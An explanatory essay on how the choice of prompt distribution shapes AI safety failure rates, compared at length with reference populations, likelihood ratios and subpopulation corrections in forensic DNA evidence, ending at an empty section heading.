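# Choosing the prompt distribution for AI safety evaluations: lessons from reference populations in forensic DNA

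## Why a DNA match and an AI failure rate both need a population

In forensic science, a reference population is the group of people in which an analyst works out how common a trait is, such as a blood type or a set of DNA markers. A match between a suspect and a crime-scene sample is stronger evidence when the trait is rarer, and a trait can be common in one group and rare in another, so the choice of group matters. People who test AI models for safety face a related choice. They give a model a collection of prompts (requests or tasks), count the responses that show some dangerous behaviour, and report a rate, which could have been very different with another collection. The target distribution is the distribution of prompts or tasks that the testers want to draw a conclusion about.

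Forensic scientists have argued over their version of this problem for longer than AI evaluators have. US courts began admitting DNA evidence in the late 1980s. Several state supreme courts then found that the method lacked general acceptance because of a dispute over how to estimate the frequency of a DNA profile, according to *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025), a chapter of a manual for judges. A US National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 1992, and after heavy criticism of its report the Academy convened a second committee. The second committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), largely ended the argument in court. AI evaluation has no settled practice of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing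 the most capable systems.

### From alleles to a likelihood ratio

The DNA in a human cell nucleus is arranged in 23 pairs of chromosomes, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. A locus is a position on a chromosome, and alleles are the variants of the DNA found at a locus in different people. Everyone has two alleles at each locus (the sex chromosomes aside). A person is a homozygote at a locus if the two alleles are the same and a heterozygote if they differ. A person's DNA profile lists the pair of alleles that a forensic laboratory reads at each of several loci.

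Suppose the DNA profile from a bloodstain matches the suspect's. Leaving laboratory error aside, either the suspect left the blood or somebody else with the same profile did. Forensic scientists call these competing explanations propositions. To judge how plausible the second one is, the analyst needs to know how common the profile is among other people. Counting matches in a database won't work, because four loci with 20 alleles each already allow about 2 billion profiles, and most profiles appear in no database. The analyst has to estimate the profile's frequency from the frequencies of its individual alleles.

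Take a single locus where allele A accounts for 0.1 of all the alleles in the population and allele B for 0.2, and let both the suspect and the bloodstain be AB. If people choose their partners without regard to these alleles, the chance of getting A from the mother and B from the father is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The reverse, B from the mother and A from the father, has the same chance, and the laboratory cannot tell the two apart. The frequency of AB heterozygotes is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. An AA homozygote needs an A from both parents, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In general, for alleles with frequencies p and q, the heterozygote has frequency 2pq and the homozygotes p² and q². Geneticists call these the Hardy–Weinberg proportions. (Real populations contain subgroups whose members tend to have children with one another, and the 1996 committee adjusted for this with a subpopulation correction,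 θ.)

The match probability is the probability that a person other than the suspect has the same profile. Here it is 0.04, or 1 in 25. The likelihood ratio sets the two propositions against each other:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the match if the suspect left the blood) ÷ (probability of the match if an unrelated person left it) = 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25

The numerator of the likelihood ratio is 1 because, without a laboratory error, the suspect's own blood is certain to match. In this simple case, the ratio is therefore 1 divided by the match probability.

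A likelihood ratio of 25 means that the match is 25 times as probable if the suspect left the blood as if an unrelated person did. Concluding that the suspect is 25 times as likely as anyone else to have left it is a mistake that lawyers and statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy, although Kaye also finds it in statements by judges, journalists, scientists and defence lawyers. The odds that the suspect is the source are the odds based on the other evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 100, a ratio of 25 raises them to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

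A match at one locus is rarely strong evidence. When loci are independent, though, the analyst multiplies their genotype frequencies, and ten loci as informative as this one would give a match probability of about 1 in 95 trillion.

This arithmetic requires the 0.1 and the 0.2, which are facts about a population. The National Research Council committee reported allele frequencies for DQA, a locus then in wide forensic use, from samples of 224 Black people and 413 white people. One allele had a frequency of 11.8% in the Black sample and 20.1% in the white sample. If a suspect and a bloodstain were both homozygous for it, the match probability would be about 1.4% using the Black sample's frequency and 4.0% using the white sample's. The likelihood ratio for the same evidence would therefore be about 72 or about 25, depending on the population used. The samples are small, but the direct counts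 of such homozygotes (0.9% and 4.4%) differ in the same direction.

The National Research Council committee also drafted an instruction that judges could use to explain a match probability to a jury, with a blank for the name of the population. The committee conceded that the blank is not always easy to fill, since someone must decide whether the sample should be local or national and whether it should include both sexes.

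### A failure rate as a weighted sum

An AI model fails when its response shows the dangerous behaviour under study, for example disclosing a secret such as a password to someone who should not have it. A grader, either a person or another model, labels each response as a failure or not. The failure rate is the share of cases in the target distribution in which the model fails.

Prompts are not all alike, and it helps to sort them into prompt groups: sets of prompts with something in common, such as a use or a type of user. Each group has its own failure rate, r, and its own weight, w, which is the group's share of the target distribution. If the groups do not overlap and together cover everything in the target, then

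failure rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the weights add up to 1. A model can also answer the same prompt safely on one run and badly on the next. So each r is an average both over the prompts in the group and over repeated runs of each prompt.

A hypothetical model fails once in 100,000 prompts in ordinary chat, once in 1,000 when it writes code with access to credentials, and once in 20 on hostile prompts, which are written to make it fail. The table shows its overall failure rate under two target distributions, a mild mix of these prompts and a harsh one.

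| Prompt group | Failure rate in the group | Weight, mild mix | Failures per 100,000 prompts | Weight, harsh mix | Failures per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 0.98 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Coding with credentials | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 19% | 19 |
| Hostile prompts | 1 in 20 | 0.1% | 5 | 1% | 50 |
| Whole distribution | | 100% | about 8 | 100% | about 70 |

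The overall rate is almost nine times as high under the harsh mix, even though the model is the same. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, the choice of weights can put it anywhere between the lowest, 1 failure per 100,000, and the highest, 5,000 per 100,000.

The table also shows that hostile prompts supply more than 60% of the failures under the mild mix, though they are only one prompt in a thousand. If their true share were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, with the share of ordinary chat reduced to match, the overall rate would rise from about 8 to about 13 per 100,000. The most important number is therefore the tiny share of hostile prompts, which is hard to measure because hostile users have good reason to look like ordinary ones.

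A failure rate measured on hand-picked prompts therefore describes only those prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) presents a way to choose which prompts to run many times, so that testers find more failures on the same budget, but it warns that failure rates within the selected prompts are not estimates of reliability across the whole population of prompts. Testers who know how much weight each group of prompts has in the target distribution can still estimate the overall rate. They can run thousands of hostile prompts and relatively few ordinary ones, measure each group's failure rate, and then apply the target's weights. The distribution they draw prompts from is called the sampling distribution, and it need not resemble the target.

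### Why an auditor and a developer may choose differently

The developer is the company that trains the model or substantially extends what an existing model can do. The auditor is an independent outside party that checks the developer's safety claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to non-public information for this work.

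A developer about to release a model wants to know what its users will encounter, and it has records of what they have asked before. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took de-identified users' conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and they contrasted this deployment simulation with tests on prompts that earlier models had handled badly. They note that their forecasts hold only for traffic like the traffic they sampled. This is a sensible target for a release decision, but it makes the model look better if most of the traffic is harmless, as in the mild mix above.

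An auditor has reasons to want a harsher mix of prompts. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest inside developers, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests to meet a launch date. They argue that auditors should set their own metrics rather than only validate the ones the company has picked. They ask for test inputs that represent real use and for tests of safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, which require two different distributions. A harsher mix also makes sense because the share of hostile prompts in last month's traffic can change, since more people will try a trick once they learn that it works.

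Part of the difference arises because auditors without access to the developer's representative private data have to use public collections of conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this constraint, and the public data gave weaker forecasts in their tests.

So the developer may publish a failure rate of 8 per 100,000 and the auditor 70 per 100,000, and both may have measured correctly. The rates differ because the two weighted the types of prompts differently, but a reader who sees only the overall rates will think they disagree about how the model behaves.

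Legislation has made this dispute a practical one but does not resolve it. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), quotes the statute as requiring an "independent audit of compliance". Such an audit does not in itself call for a failure rate, so an auditor and a developer who want one would still have to agree on the prompts.

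### The comparison, row by row

The likeness between the two fields is a hypothesis to test, and one reason for caution is that match probabilities and failure rates have different uses. A court uses a match probability, as one part of a likelihood ratio, to help decide between two accounts of a past event. Testers want to know the failure rate itself, and they don't need to compare rival propositions or apply prior odds to learn how often the model fails. The two quantities are alike in that both depend on frequencies in some population and change when that population does.

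| Forensic DNA | AI safety evaluation | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Reference population | Target distribution | What the number is about |
| Database of sampled people | Test set of sampled prompts | Where the frequencies come from |
| Subgroup of the population | Prompt group | A part that may differ from the average |
| Laboratory | Grader | Turns raw material into a result, with some errors |

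The comparison is stronger in some rows than in others. Forensic databases are mostly convenience samples, drawn from sources such as blood banks and paternity cases. The National Research Council committee accepted them because the DNA markers are essentially unrelated to how a person came to be in the sample. That justification often doesn't apply to a test set, since testers may have included a prompt precisely because it makes models fail.

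The committee advised against combining the risk of laboratory error with the match probability, and recommended keeping part of each sample so that an independent laboratory could repeat the test. An AI failure rate, however, already includes the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 adds about 10 false failures per 100,000 responses, more than all the real failures under the mild mix.

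## Which people a DNA match is compared with, and when that is decided

The reference population for a DNA match consists of the people who could have left the trace if the suspect did not. The National Research Council committee treated the unknown source as a random member of the population of possible suspects. That population depends on the crime. For example, a theft inside a locked office has different, and fewer, possible suspects than an assault at a motorway rest stop. No laboratory has a DNA database of exactly those people, so analysts have to choose one or more broad groups, such as Hispanic Americans, and use databases for those instead. They assume that a profile is as common among offenders in a group as among everyone else in it. Kaye bases this assumption on the biology of the markers.

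### Why the suspect's ancestry does not settle the choice

It seems natural to choose the suspect's own group. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. The match probability belongs to the proposition that someone other than the suspect left the trace.
2. If that proposition is true, the DNA in the trace is the unknown person's, and the chance of finding this profile depends on the unknown person's ancestry.
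3. The suspect's ancestry therefore matters only as a clue to the unknown person's ancestry.
4. In most cases it is a poor clue, because nothing connects the two people.
5. So in most cases the suspect's ancestry does not determine the reference population.

Step 4 can fail. In an isolated village, the suspect and the other possible sources may well share their ancestry. The police may also have picked up the suspect because a witness described the attacker as having that ancestry. But in that case the witness's description determines the group, which would be the same whoever the suspect was.

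We can check this argument with numbers using a puzzle that statisticians call the island problem. Slooten and Meester (2012) work through many versions of it in *Forensic identification*. In the simplest, an unknown inhabitant of an island commits a crime and leaves a trace with a certain profile. Each inhabitant has that profile with probability p, independently of the others. The police test a random inhabitant, who has it. How probable is it that this person is the culprit?

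Suppose there are N other inhabitants, everyone was equally suspect at the start, and the profile has frequency p. On average, Np innocent people also have the profile, and the probability that the suspect is the culprit is 1/(1 + Np). With 100 other inhabitants and a profile frequency of 0.04, this probability is 20%, as in the earlier bloodstain example.

Now divide the island into an east village, where 1% of people have the profile, and a west village, where 9% do. The suspect lives in the east, and each village has 100 other inhabitants. On average one innocent person in the east and nine in the west have the profile, so the odds that the suspect is the culprit are 1 to 10. An expert and a court can reach those odds by two routes:

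| What the court knows at the start | Odds at the start | Likelihood ratio | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any profile | 1 to 200 | 20 | 1 to 10 |
| The culprit's profile, but not the suspect's | 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 1 to 10 |

On the first route, the suspect is one of 201 equally likely people. On average, 5% of the other 200 have the profile, and 1 divided by 0.05 is 20.

The second route starts after the laboratory has read the profile from the trace. The profile is nine times as common in the west village, so suspicion has already shifted towards the people there. Each person's share of the suspicion is proportional to their chance of having the profile. That chance is 0.01 for the suspect, and the chances of the other 200 people add up to 10, so the odds that the suspect is the culprit are 1 to 1,000. The remaining evidence is that the suspect has the profile too. This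 is certain if the suspect is the culprit and has a probability of 0.01 otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is 100.

An expert who reports a likelihood ratio of 100, using the frequency in the suspect's own village, is therefore correct as long as the court starts from odds of 1 to 1,000. If the court multiplied 100 by odds of 1 to 200, it would get odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 33% instead of 9%. If the suspect came from the west village and each village again had 100 other inhabitants, the final odds would still be 1 to 10. In this example, the suspect's ancestry changes the likelihood ratio on the second route but not the strength of the whole case.

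Slooten and Meester prove that, in general, moving information about the culprit from the evidence to the background can change the likelihood ratio but never the final odds. They expect lawyers to exploit the choice between likelihood ratios. In the example, the prosecution would prefer 100 and the defence 20, and both could defend their choice. But using 100 requires the court to have adjusted its starting odds for the culprit's profile, which few jurors would think to do. Using 20 requires someone to say how likely each village was to contain the culprit, which is for the court to judge and not the expert. Slooten and Meester suggest that the expert could avoid both problems by reporting the profile's frequency in each group separately.

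### The American rule, and an objection to it

The National Research Council committee had already recommended something close to this. Its Recommendation 4.1 does not base the choice of database on the suspect's race. If the analyst knows the race of the person who left the trace, they use the database for that race. Otherwise, they calculate the match probability for every racial group to which possible suspects belong.

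In one of the committee's examples, a four-locus profile has a match probability of 1 in 31 million among white Americans, 1 in 17 million among Black Americans and 1 in 12 million among Hispanic Americans. A court that wants a single figure can use the highest probability, 1 in 12 million, which favors the defendant most. The committee warned that the groups could differ more for other profiles.

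Recommendation 4.3 covers people from groups without an adequate database, such as several American Indian and Inuit tribes. The analyst repeats the calculation with data from each of several closely related groups. Geography or a physical anthropologist can guide the choice of groups. The committee wanted to limit their number because an expert who may try any population can keep looking until one supports the desired conclusion. It insisted on closely related groups to discourage anyone from choosing a population "solely because it has a set of frequencies favorable" to their side. It did not say how many groups are too many, or who should settle a dispute about which ones are closely related.

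The population geneticists David Balding and Richard Nichols rejected step 4 of the argument above. They argued that the suspect and the unknown source are likely to be more similar than two people drawn at random from the whole population, even when nobody knows which subgroup they come from. They concluded that the calculation should always assume a shared subgroup.

In the two-village example, suppose the culprit and the suspect come from the same village, which is equally likely to be either one. Before the laboratory examines the trace, the chance that a given villager has the profile is 5%. Once the laboratory finds that the culprit has it, the village is probably the western one, and the chance that an innocent neighbour also has the profile rises to 8.2%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 20 to about 12.

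The committee called the assumption "unnecessarily conservative", meaning that it favours the defendant more than the facts justify. It would assume a shared subgroup only with good reason, for example if the suspect and all the possible perpetrators came from the same small, isolated town. The committee is surely right that the assumption is usually false in a large city. But in a four-locus example for white Americans, the assumption only lowers the likelihood ratio from 379 million to 120 million at the value of θ that the committee considered conservative for cities, which is unlikely to change a jury's decision. The dispute matters more for degraded samples, where the laboratory can read only a few loci and the likelihood ratio is already small.

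### Two California cases

California's courts had to decide whether a jury may hear how common a DNA profile is in several groups when nobody knows the culprit's ancestry. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Pizarro* (2003), the defendant was half Hispanic and half white, so the prosecution's expert had calculated the profile's frequency among Hispanic and white people. The court objected to choosing the groups by the defendant's ancestry. More broadly, it held that a frequency for any group was irrelevant unless other evidence could show that the culprit more likely than not belonged to that group. On this reasoning, the profile's frequency among Hispanic people doesn't matter if the culprit is Asian.

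This second ruling cast doubt on the standard practice of reporting figures for several groups, and it did not last. The Supreme Court of California decided *People v. Wilson* in 2006, after a jury had convicted William Wilson of murdering a 13-year-old girl. Blood on her clothes matched Wilson's DNA profile. A prosecution expert testified that the profile would occur in 1 in 96 billion white people, 1 in 180 billion Hispanics and 1 in 340 billion African Americans. Witnesses had described Wilson as a light-skinned Black man, so a rule that used the defendant's own group would have given the jury the most damaging of the three figures.

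Wilson's lawyers relied on *Pizarro*. The Supreme Court agreed with *Pizarro* that an expert should not give figures for the defendant's group alone, but overruled the rest of the decision. It reasoned that if the jury thought there was a 51% probability that the culprit was white, a figure for white people alone would leave the jury uninformed about the other 49%. The court also drew on an article in which Kaye pointed out that the logic of *Pizarro* has no natural stopping point. Even if everyone knew that the culprit was Asian, the figure for Asians would be open to the same objection, because Asian Americans include people of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and many other origins.

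The *Pizarro* court had worried that jurors would focus on the most damaging number in a range, or would start to think about the defendant's race. The Supreme Court of California replied that figures for several groups draw attention away from the defendant's race, and that it saw no reason to underestimate jurors. It offered no evidence about how jurors reason, but it hardly needed any in this case. Earth had fewer than 7 billion people, so 1 in 96 billion and 1 in 340 billion mean the same thing in practice. Such evidence would have mattered more if the figures had been 1 in 50 and 1 in 500.

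Wilson's lawyers also relied on the wording of Recommendation 4.1, which calls for *all* the racial groups to which possible suspects belong. They pointed out that significant numbers of Asians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans lived near the scene. The court answered that the range need not include every group. The committee had suggested only four in its own summary, and the defence was free to present figures for others. This reading makes the rule workable, but it leaves the first choice of groups to the prosecution's expert.

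The court also accepted that an expert could, in a suitable case, give only the figure most favourable to the defendant. Prosecutors did this in *People v. Nelson*, a Supreme Court of California case about a 1976 murder. Even that figure was 1 in 930 sextillion (a sextillion is 1 followed by 21 zeros).

### Current practice in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Allele frequency databases and reporting guidance for the DNA (short tandem repeat) profiling*, last updated in July 2024, covers five population groups: white, Black African or Caribbean, South Asian, East and South East Asian, and Middle Eastern or North African. UK laboratories do not quote likelihood ratios above about 1 billion. The ratio for a full modern profile normally exceeds that in every group, so the choice of group matters mainly for partial profiles and mixtures of several people's DNA.

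In such a case, an analyst can either calculate the likelihood ratio for each relevant group and report the lowest, or use only the suspect's group and apply a θ adjustment, which lowers the ratio.

The second method resembles the mistake that the California courts condemned, but it does not assume that the culprit shares the suspect's ancestry. The Regulator's reason for it is that the resulting number is almost certain to favour the defendant. People's profiles tend to contain alleles that are common in their own group, so the suspect's group tends to give a higher match probability than the true source's group would. The θ adjustment raises it further.

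The Regulator supports this with a simulation of 16-locus profiles from four of the five groups. In more than 99.9% of cases, using the suspect's own group with a θ of 0.03 gave a lower likelihood ratio than using any of the other three groups without an adjustment. For mixtures of two people's DNA, the share was at least 99.3%. Wilson's profile is an exception to the general tendency, because it was rarest in the database for African Americans. But the figures for African Americans and white people differed by a factor of about 3.5, and applying a θ of 0.03 across nine loci would probably have more than made up for this difference.

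Where the choice of group affects the likelihood ratio, the expert's report has to name the group or groups and explain why the expert chose them. This requirement is useful because the groups are rough. Somali people, for example, have allele frequencies closest to those in the Middle Eastern and North African database, but the Forensic Science Regulator expects that analysts will often compare them with the Black database because of their appearance and the location of their country. One purpose of the relatively high θ is to keep the result conservative when this happens.

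The Regulator also considered a single database that would weight each group by its share of the national or regional population, but advised against it for general casework. The calculation is difficult for mixtures, and it adds a dispute over whether the nation or the region represents the possible perpetrators. The weights would play the same role as the assumption that each villager on the island was equally likely to be the culprit, which the likelihood ratio of 20 relied on. Forensic scientists can avoid choosing weights by reporting each group separately, but anyone who wants a single failure rate for an AI model has to choose them.

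### The reference class problem

The Somali example is an instance of what philosophers call the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek writes that we can classify the same event in various ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency in some class of events. Hájek argues that versions of it also affect the main rival theories of probability.

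Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson discussed how this problem arises in court in 2001, using the case of a heroin smuggler named Charles Shonubi. The judge who sentenced him had to estimate how much heroin he had brought in on earlier trips, and based the estimate on the amounts that customs officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi belonged to many other groups, and using a different one could have led to a different sentence.

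Allen and Pardo (2007) argued from problems of this kind, in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, that mathematical models can explain the value of legal evidence only to a very limited extent. DNA match probabilities were among their examples. Dale Nance, replying in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), conceded that reference class problems are everywhere but denied that they rule out formal analysis. Nance argued that a witness can select a class, and the judge or jury can use the result as a tool. Nance also denied that researchers in the field had ever assumed there was a uniquely correct class that one could find without judgement. Pardo and Allen (2017) answered Nance and other critics, and discussed how probability models relate to accounts of legal proof based on explanations.

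The two sides agree that someone has to choose the class. They disagree about how informative a number is once we know it depends on that choice, and forensic DNA suggests that the answer varies from case to case. If the figures for the reasonable groups are 1 in 12 million, 1 in 17 million and 1 in 31 million, the choice is harmless and the number is informative. If they are 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000, Allen and Pardo's complaint is a serious one. The court then has to decide which people could have committed the crime, which can't be determined from population genetics.

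Edward Cheng proposed a way to choose a reference class in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*. Cheng worried that, without a principle for preferring some categories to others, statistics are open to manipulation. Cheng's solution comes from model selection theory, the part of statistics for choosing among models of the same data. A more detailed model fits the available data better, but past some point it also fits random variation in the data and predicts new cases worse. Similarly, a narrower reference class resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer observations, so any frequency calculated from it is less certain.

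The National Research Council committee used similar reasoning when it considered separate databases for each region of the United States. Allele frequencies within a racial group varied little between regions, and the committee judged that the uncertainty from smaller samples would probably outweigh any gain from local data. Such reasoning can show whether a database for Georgia is worth having, but whether the culprit might have come from outside Georgia depends on the facts of the crime.

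### Why the choice should come before the results

Choosing a reference population takes judgement, so an analyst who already knows which choice helps which side may choose differently, even without meaning to. To address this risk, an expert commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics advised that scientists should ideally set the propositions before they know how the contested DNA compares with the suspect's (Gill, Hicks and colleagues, 2018, *DNA commission of the International society for forensic genetics*). The commission also advised that the propositions should be precise and include information on the relevant population.

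The scientist needs only some of the facts of the case to do this. It is relevant that the crime took place in the United Kingdom, because this helps the scientist select the database, but not that a witness recognised Mr Jones, because this affects the prior odds, which are for the court to assess. The scientist may also examine the trace beforehand, for instance to see whether it is a mixture.

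Gill and colleagues give an example of the problem with including the result in the propositions. Suppose the first proposition is "the matching DNA comes from the suspect" and the second is "the matching DNA comes from an unknown person". A match is then certain under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence appears worthless however rare the profile is. Deleting the word "matching" from both propositions fixes this.

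In another of their examples, the police accuse two men, Smith and Doe, of the same murder, and a sample from the victim's body contains DNA from three people. An analyst could compare the proposition that both men contributed with the proposition that neither did. The likelihood ratio might be very large, which would count against both men, but only because Smith's profile fits so well. When the analyst evaluates the men separately, the results are about 10 million times as probable if Smith contributed as if he did not, but about 100 times as probable if Doe did not contribute as if he did.

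The rule about timing has exceptions. After an unexpected result, the scientist may go back to investigating and form new propositions. Gill and colleagues also accept that there is no true likelihood ratio, because the value always depends on the propositions, the data and the model. They want the scientist to disclose all three so that a court can see the basis for the number.

The rule also allows an analyst to learn about the reference population from the trace. Slooten and Meester imagine a hair from a crime scene that an expert says must have come from a member of a particular group. The police later find a suspect from that group whose DNA matches the hair. Only the profile's frequency within the group is relevant here, and a laboratory that automatically reported the frequency in a default population would misstate the value of the match. The analyst narrowed the population using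 a fact about the hair's source, and would have done the same for any suspect.

Some examiners narrow the population in a more questionable way by keeping only the database entries that most resemble the trace. A fingerprint examiner, for example, might search a database for the prints most similar to the one from the crime scene and calculate the likelihood ratio from those alone. *Effects of prescreening for likelihood ratio approaches in forensic source identification* (Borchert, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this practice on simulated data and on real trace-element and fingerprint data. Prescreening could give an accurate likelihood ratio when the population contained hidden subgroups, because it picked out the relevant subgroup. But it could also make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it would against the whole population.

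Narrowing the database also changes the proposition, because the alternative to the suspect becomes someone whose fingerprints look like the ones at the scene, rather than someone from the general population. Two examiners who keep different numbers of similar prints are therefore answering slightly different questions, and their likelihood ratios can differ even if neither has made an error. Borchert and colleagues conclude that an examiner who narrows the database should report how they narrowed it, and by how much, alongside the likelihood ratio.

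## The subpopulation correction for DNA match probabilities

After choosing a database, an analyst uses its allele frequencies to calculate a match probability. The usual method, the product rule, multiplies the frequencies within each locus and then across loci, as in the bloodstain example. This works if everyone in the population draws their alleles from one common pool. But a database of white Americans includes people of Italian, Finnish and many other origins, whose families have often married within their own group, and an allele can be more common in one group than in another. The subpopulation correction, θ, allows for these differences when nobody has measured them group by group.

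### The dispute over the product rule

The journal *Science* published two opposing articles on the product rule in December 1991. In *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, Lewontin and Hartl (1991) argued that the rule was open to serious error because ethnic subgroups within the major racial categories differ genetically. They thought that only extensive sampling of many ethnic groups could make it valid. Until then, according to Jobling (2022) in *Forensic genetics through the lens of Lewontin*, Lewontin wanted laboratories to search the database for the whole profile and, if it wasn't there, assume a frequency of 1 divided by the size of the database. With a database of 500 people, no profile could then count as rarer than 1 in 500.

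In *Utility of DNA Typing in Forensic Work*, Chakraborty and Kidd (1991) replied that courts need valid estimates, not exact values. They considered estimates that err in the defendant's favour acceptable, and believed the existing data were good enough to produce such estimates for the larger racial groups in the United States.

*DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), the report of the first of the National Research Council's two committees, describes a Manhattan murder investigation in which estimates of the match probability ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion. The first figure came from counting matches in databases, and the second from multiplying allele frequencies. The committee used physical traits to explain the danger of multiplying. If one European in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin, multiplication gives 1 in 1,000 for people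 with all three. The true figure is probably higher, because the traits tend to occur together in Nordic people.

The 1992 committee did not decide whether such subgroups mattered for DNA. It assumed that they might, and proposed a method called the ceiling principle:

1. Take DNA samples from 100 people in each of 15 to 20 genetically homogeneous populations, such as English, Navajo, Vietnamese and West African people.
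2. For each allele, find the highest frequency in any of these populations. If it is below 5%, use 5%.
3. Apply the product rule to these ceiling frequencies.

If no real subgroup exceeds the ceiling frequency for any allele, the result cannot overstate the evidence. The committee accepted that the result would often understate the evidence, and reasoned that laboratories could compensate by testing more loci. Until the samples were available, analysts were to use an interim ceiling principle based on existing databases for at least three major races. For each allele, they would calculate the upper 95% confidence limit of its frequency in each race, then use the highest limit or 10%, whichever was larger.

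Critics attacked both the 1992 committee's reasoning and its sampling plan. The committee had relied on a 1972 study by Lewontin to say that subgroups within a race differ more from each other than the races do. Devlin, Risch and Roeder (1994), in *Comments on the Statistical Aspects of the NRC's Report on DNA Typing*, showed that Lewontin's method exaggerates the differences between subgroups when samples are small. A later study with larger samples had found that the races differ more than the subgroups do. Devlin, Risch and Roeder also simulated the committee's plan by drawing 15 samples of 100 people from a single set of allele frequencies. On a scale where identical populations score 1, pairs of these samples had an average similarity of only 0.916. The ceiling principle would therefore have selected high frequencies that were partly due to sampling error, even if no subgroups existed.

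The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret statistical tests that had found little sign of subgroups in the databases. The 1992 committee gave these results little weight. It calculated that, in a hypothetical population made up of two very different groups, the standard test would need nearly 1,200 people to detect the mixture, whereas comparing the groups directly would take 22. Devlin and colleagues answered that a test misses a mixture because the mixture has barely changed the genotype frequencies, which are what the analyst needs. They tried this by pooling the profiles of 1,000 African Americans and 1,000 white people as one population. The test detected the mixture 21% of the time at one locus, 55.5% at a second and every time at a third. Tests on pairs of loci detected it at least 95% of the time. This is a good answer for large subgroups, but a small subgroup could go unnoticed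 in a national database and still matter a great deal to a defendant who belongs to it.

By 1994 the opposition had split. BioWorld reported in October that Eric Lander, a member of the 1992 committee and an early critic of forensic laboratories, had joined the FBI scientist Bruce Budowle in declaring the dispute "laid to rest". But The Harvard Crimson (1994) reported that same month that Lewontin and Hartl were still challenging DNA evidence as lawyers prepared for the O.J. Simpson murder trial. *DNA Fingerprinting* (Roeder, 1994), a review of the controversy, gave one reason the argument was losing force: in most cases, people differ so much genetically that small errors in the model make no practical difference.

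The National Research Council's second committee rejected both ceiling principles in 1996. Nobody had done the sampling the full version required. Courts had used the interim version widely, but the committee found no scientific basis for the 10% figure and no statistical justification for multiplying confidence limits. Some experts and lawyers had also exploited the principle by searching for extreme frequencies in small or irrelevant databases.

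The 1996 committee had much more data than its predecessor. In one large collection of profiles, multiplying across loci predicted 33,013 matches at two loci between pairs of white people, and the actual number was 33,131. For American Indians, the prediction was 1,964 and the actual number was 2,320. At three loci, American Indians had 66 matches, compared with a predicted 32. The committee attributed this excess to their division into tribes. Lewontin and Hartl had therefore described a real effect, but it was very small in the white population, which had been the subject of much of the argument.

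### How hidden subgroups make homozygotes more common

The 1992 committee's hypothetical population shows how subgroups cause an error. Allele A has a frequency of 0.5 in Group I, which makes up 90% of the population, and 0.9 in Group II, which makes up the other 10%. Within each group, people choose partners without regard to the allele, so the Hardy–Weinberg proportions hold.

| | Share of population | Frequency of A | Frequency of AA homozygotes |
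|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 90% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Group II | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.54 | 0.306 |

An analyst who doesn't know about the groups uses the average allele frequency, 0.54, and estimates the frequency of AA homozygotes as 0.54² = 0.2916. The true frequency is 0.306.

The difference is the variance of the allele frequency between the groups. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the groups' shares of the population, p₁, p₂ and so on the frequencies of the allele in them, and p its average frequency. A variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

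variance = (w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² + …) − p²

The part in brackets is the true frequency of homozygotes, since each group contributes its own p². Moving p² to the other side gives

frequency of homozygotes = p² + variance

In the example, the variance is 0.0144, which equals the gap between 0.2916 and 0.306. Geneticists call this the Wahlund effect. Because a variance is never negative, pooled allele frequencies never overstate the frequency of homozygotes. They understate it whenever the groups differ, and in court this error counts against the defendant.

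The variance depends partly on how common the allele is. It is largest when each group has either only this allele or none of it, and then it equals p(1−p). The correction θ is the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum, so the frequency of homozygotes becomes

p² + p(1−p)θ

θ is 0 if the allele is equally common in every group and 1 if the variance reaches its maximum. In the example, θ is 0.0144 ÷ (0.54 × 0.46), or about 0.058.

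The correction matters most for rare alleles. With θ = 0.03, an allele with a frequency of 0.03 has a corrected homozygote frequency of about 0.0018, twice the uncorrected 0.0009. For an allele with a frequency of 0.3, the same θ raises the homozygote frequency by only 7%.

Subgroups have the opposite effect on heterozygotes. In the example, 46.8% of people are heterozygotes, while the pooled frequencies give 49.7%. On average, pooled frequencies overstate the share of heterozygotes, which favours the defendant. With more than two alleles, a particular heterozygote can be more common than the pooled frequencies suggest if both its alleles are unusually common in the same subgroup.

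Real groups of European descent differ far less than those in the example. The National Research Council committee compared Canadian, Swiss, French and Spanish databases at the locus D2S44. The average frequency of homozygotes within the four populations was 7.59%, and pooling them gave 7.45%. The difference corresponds to a θ of about 0.0015.

### Two recommendations with different formulas

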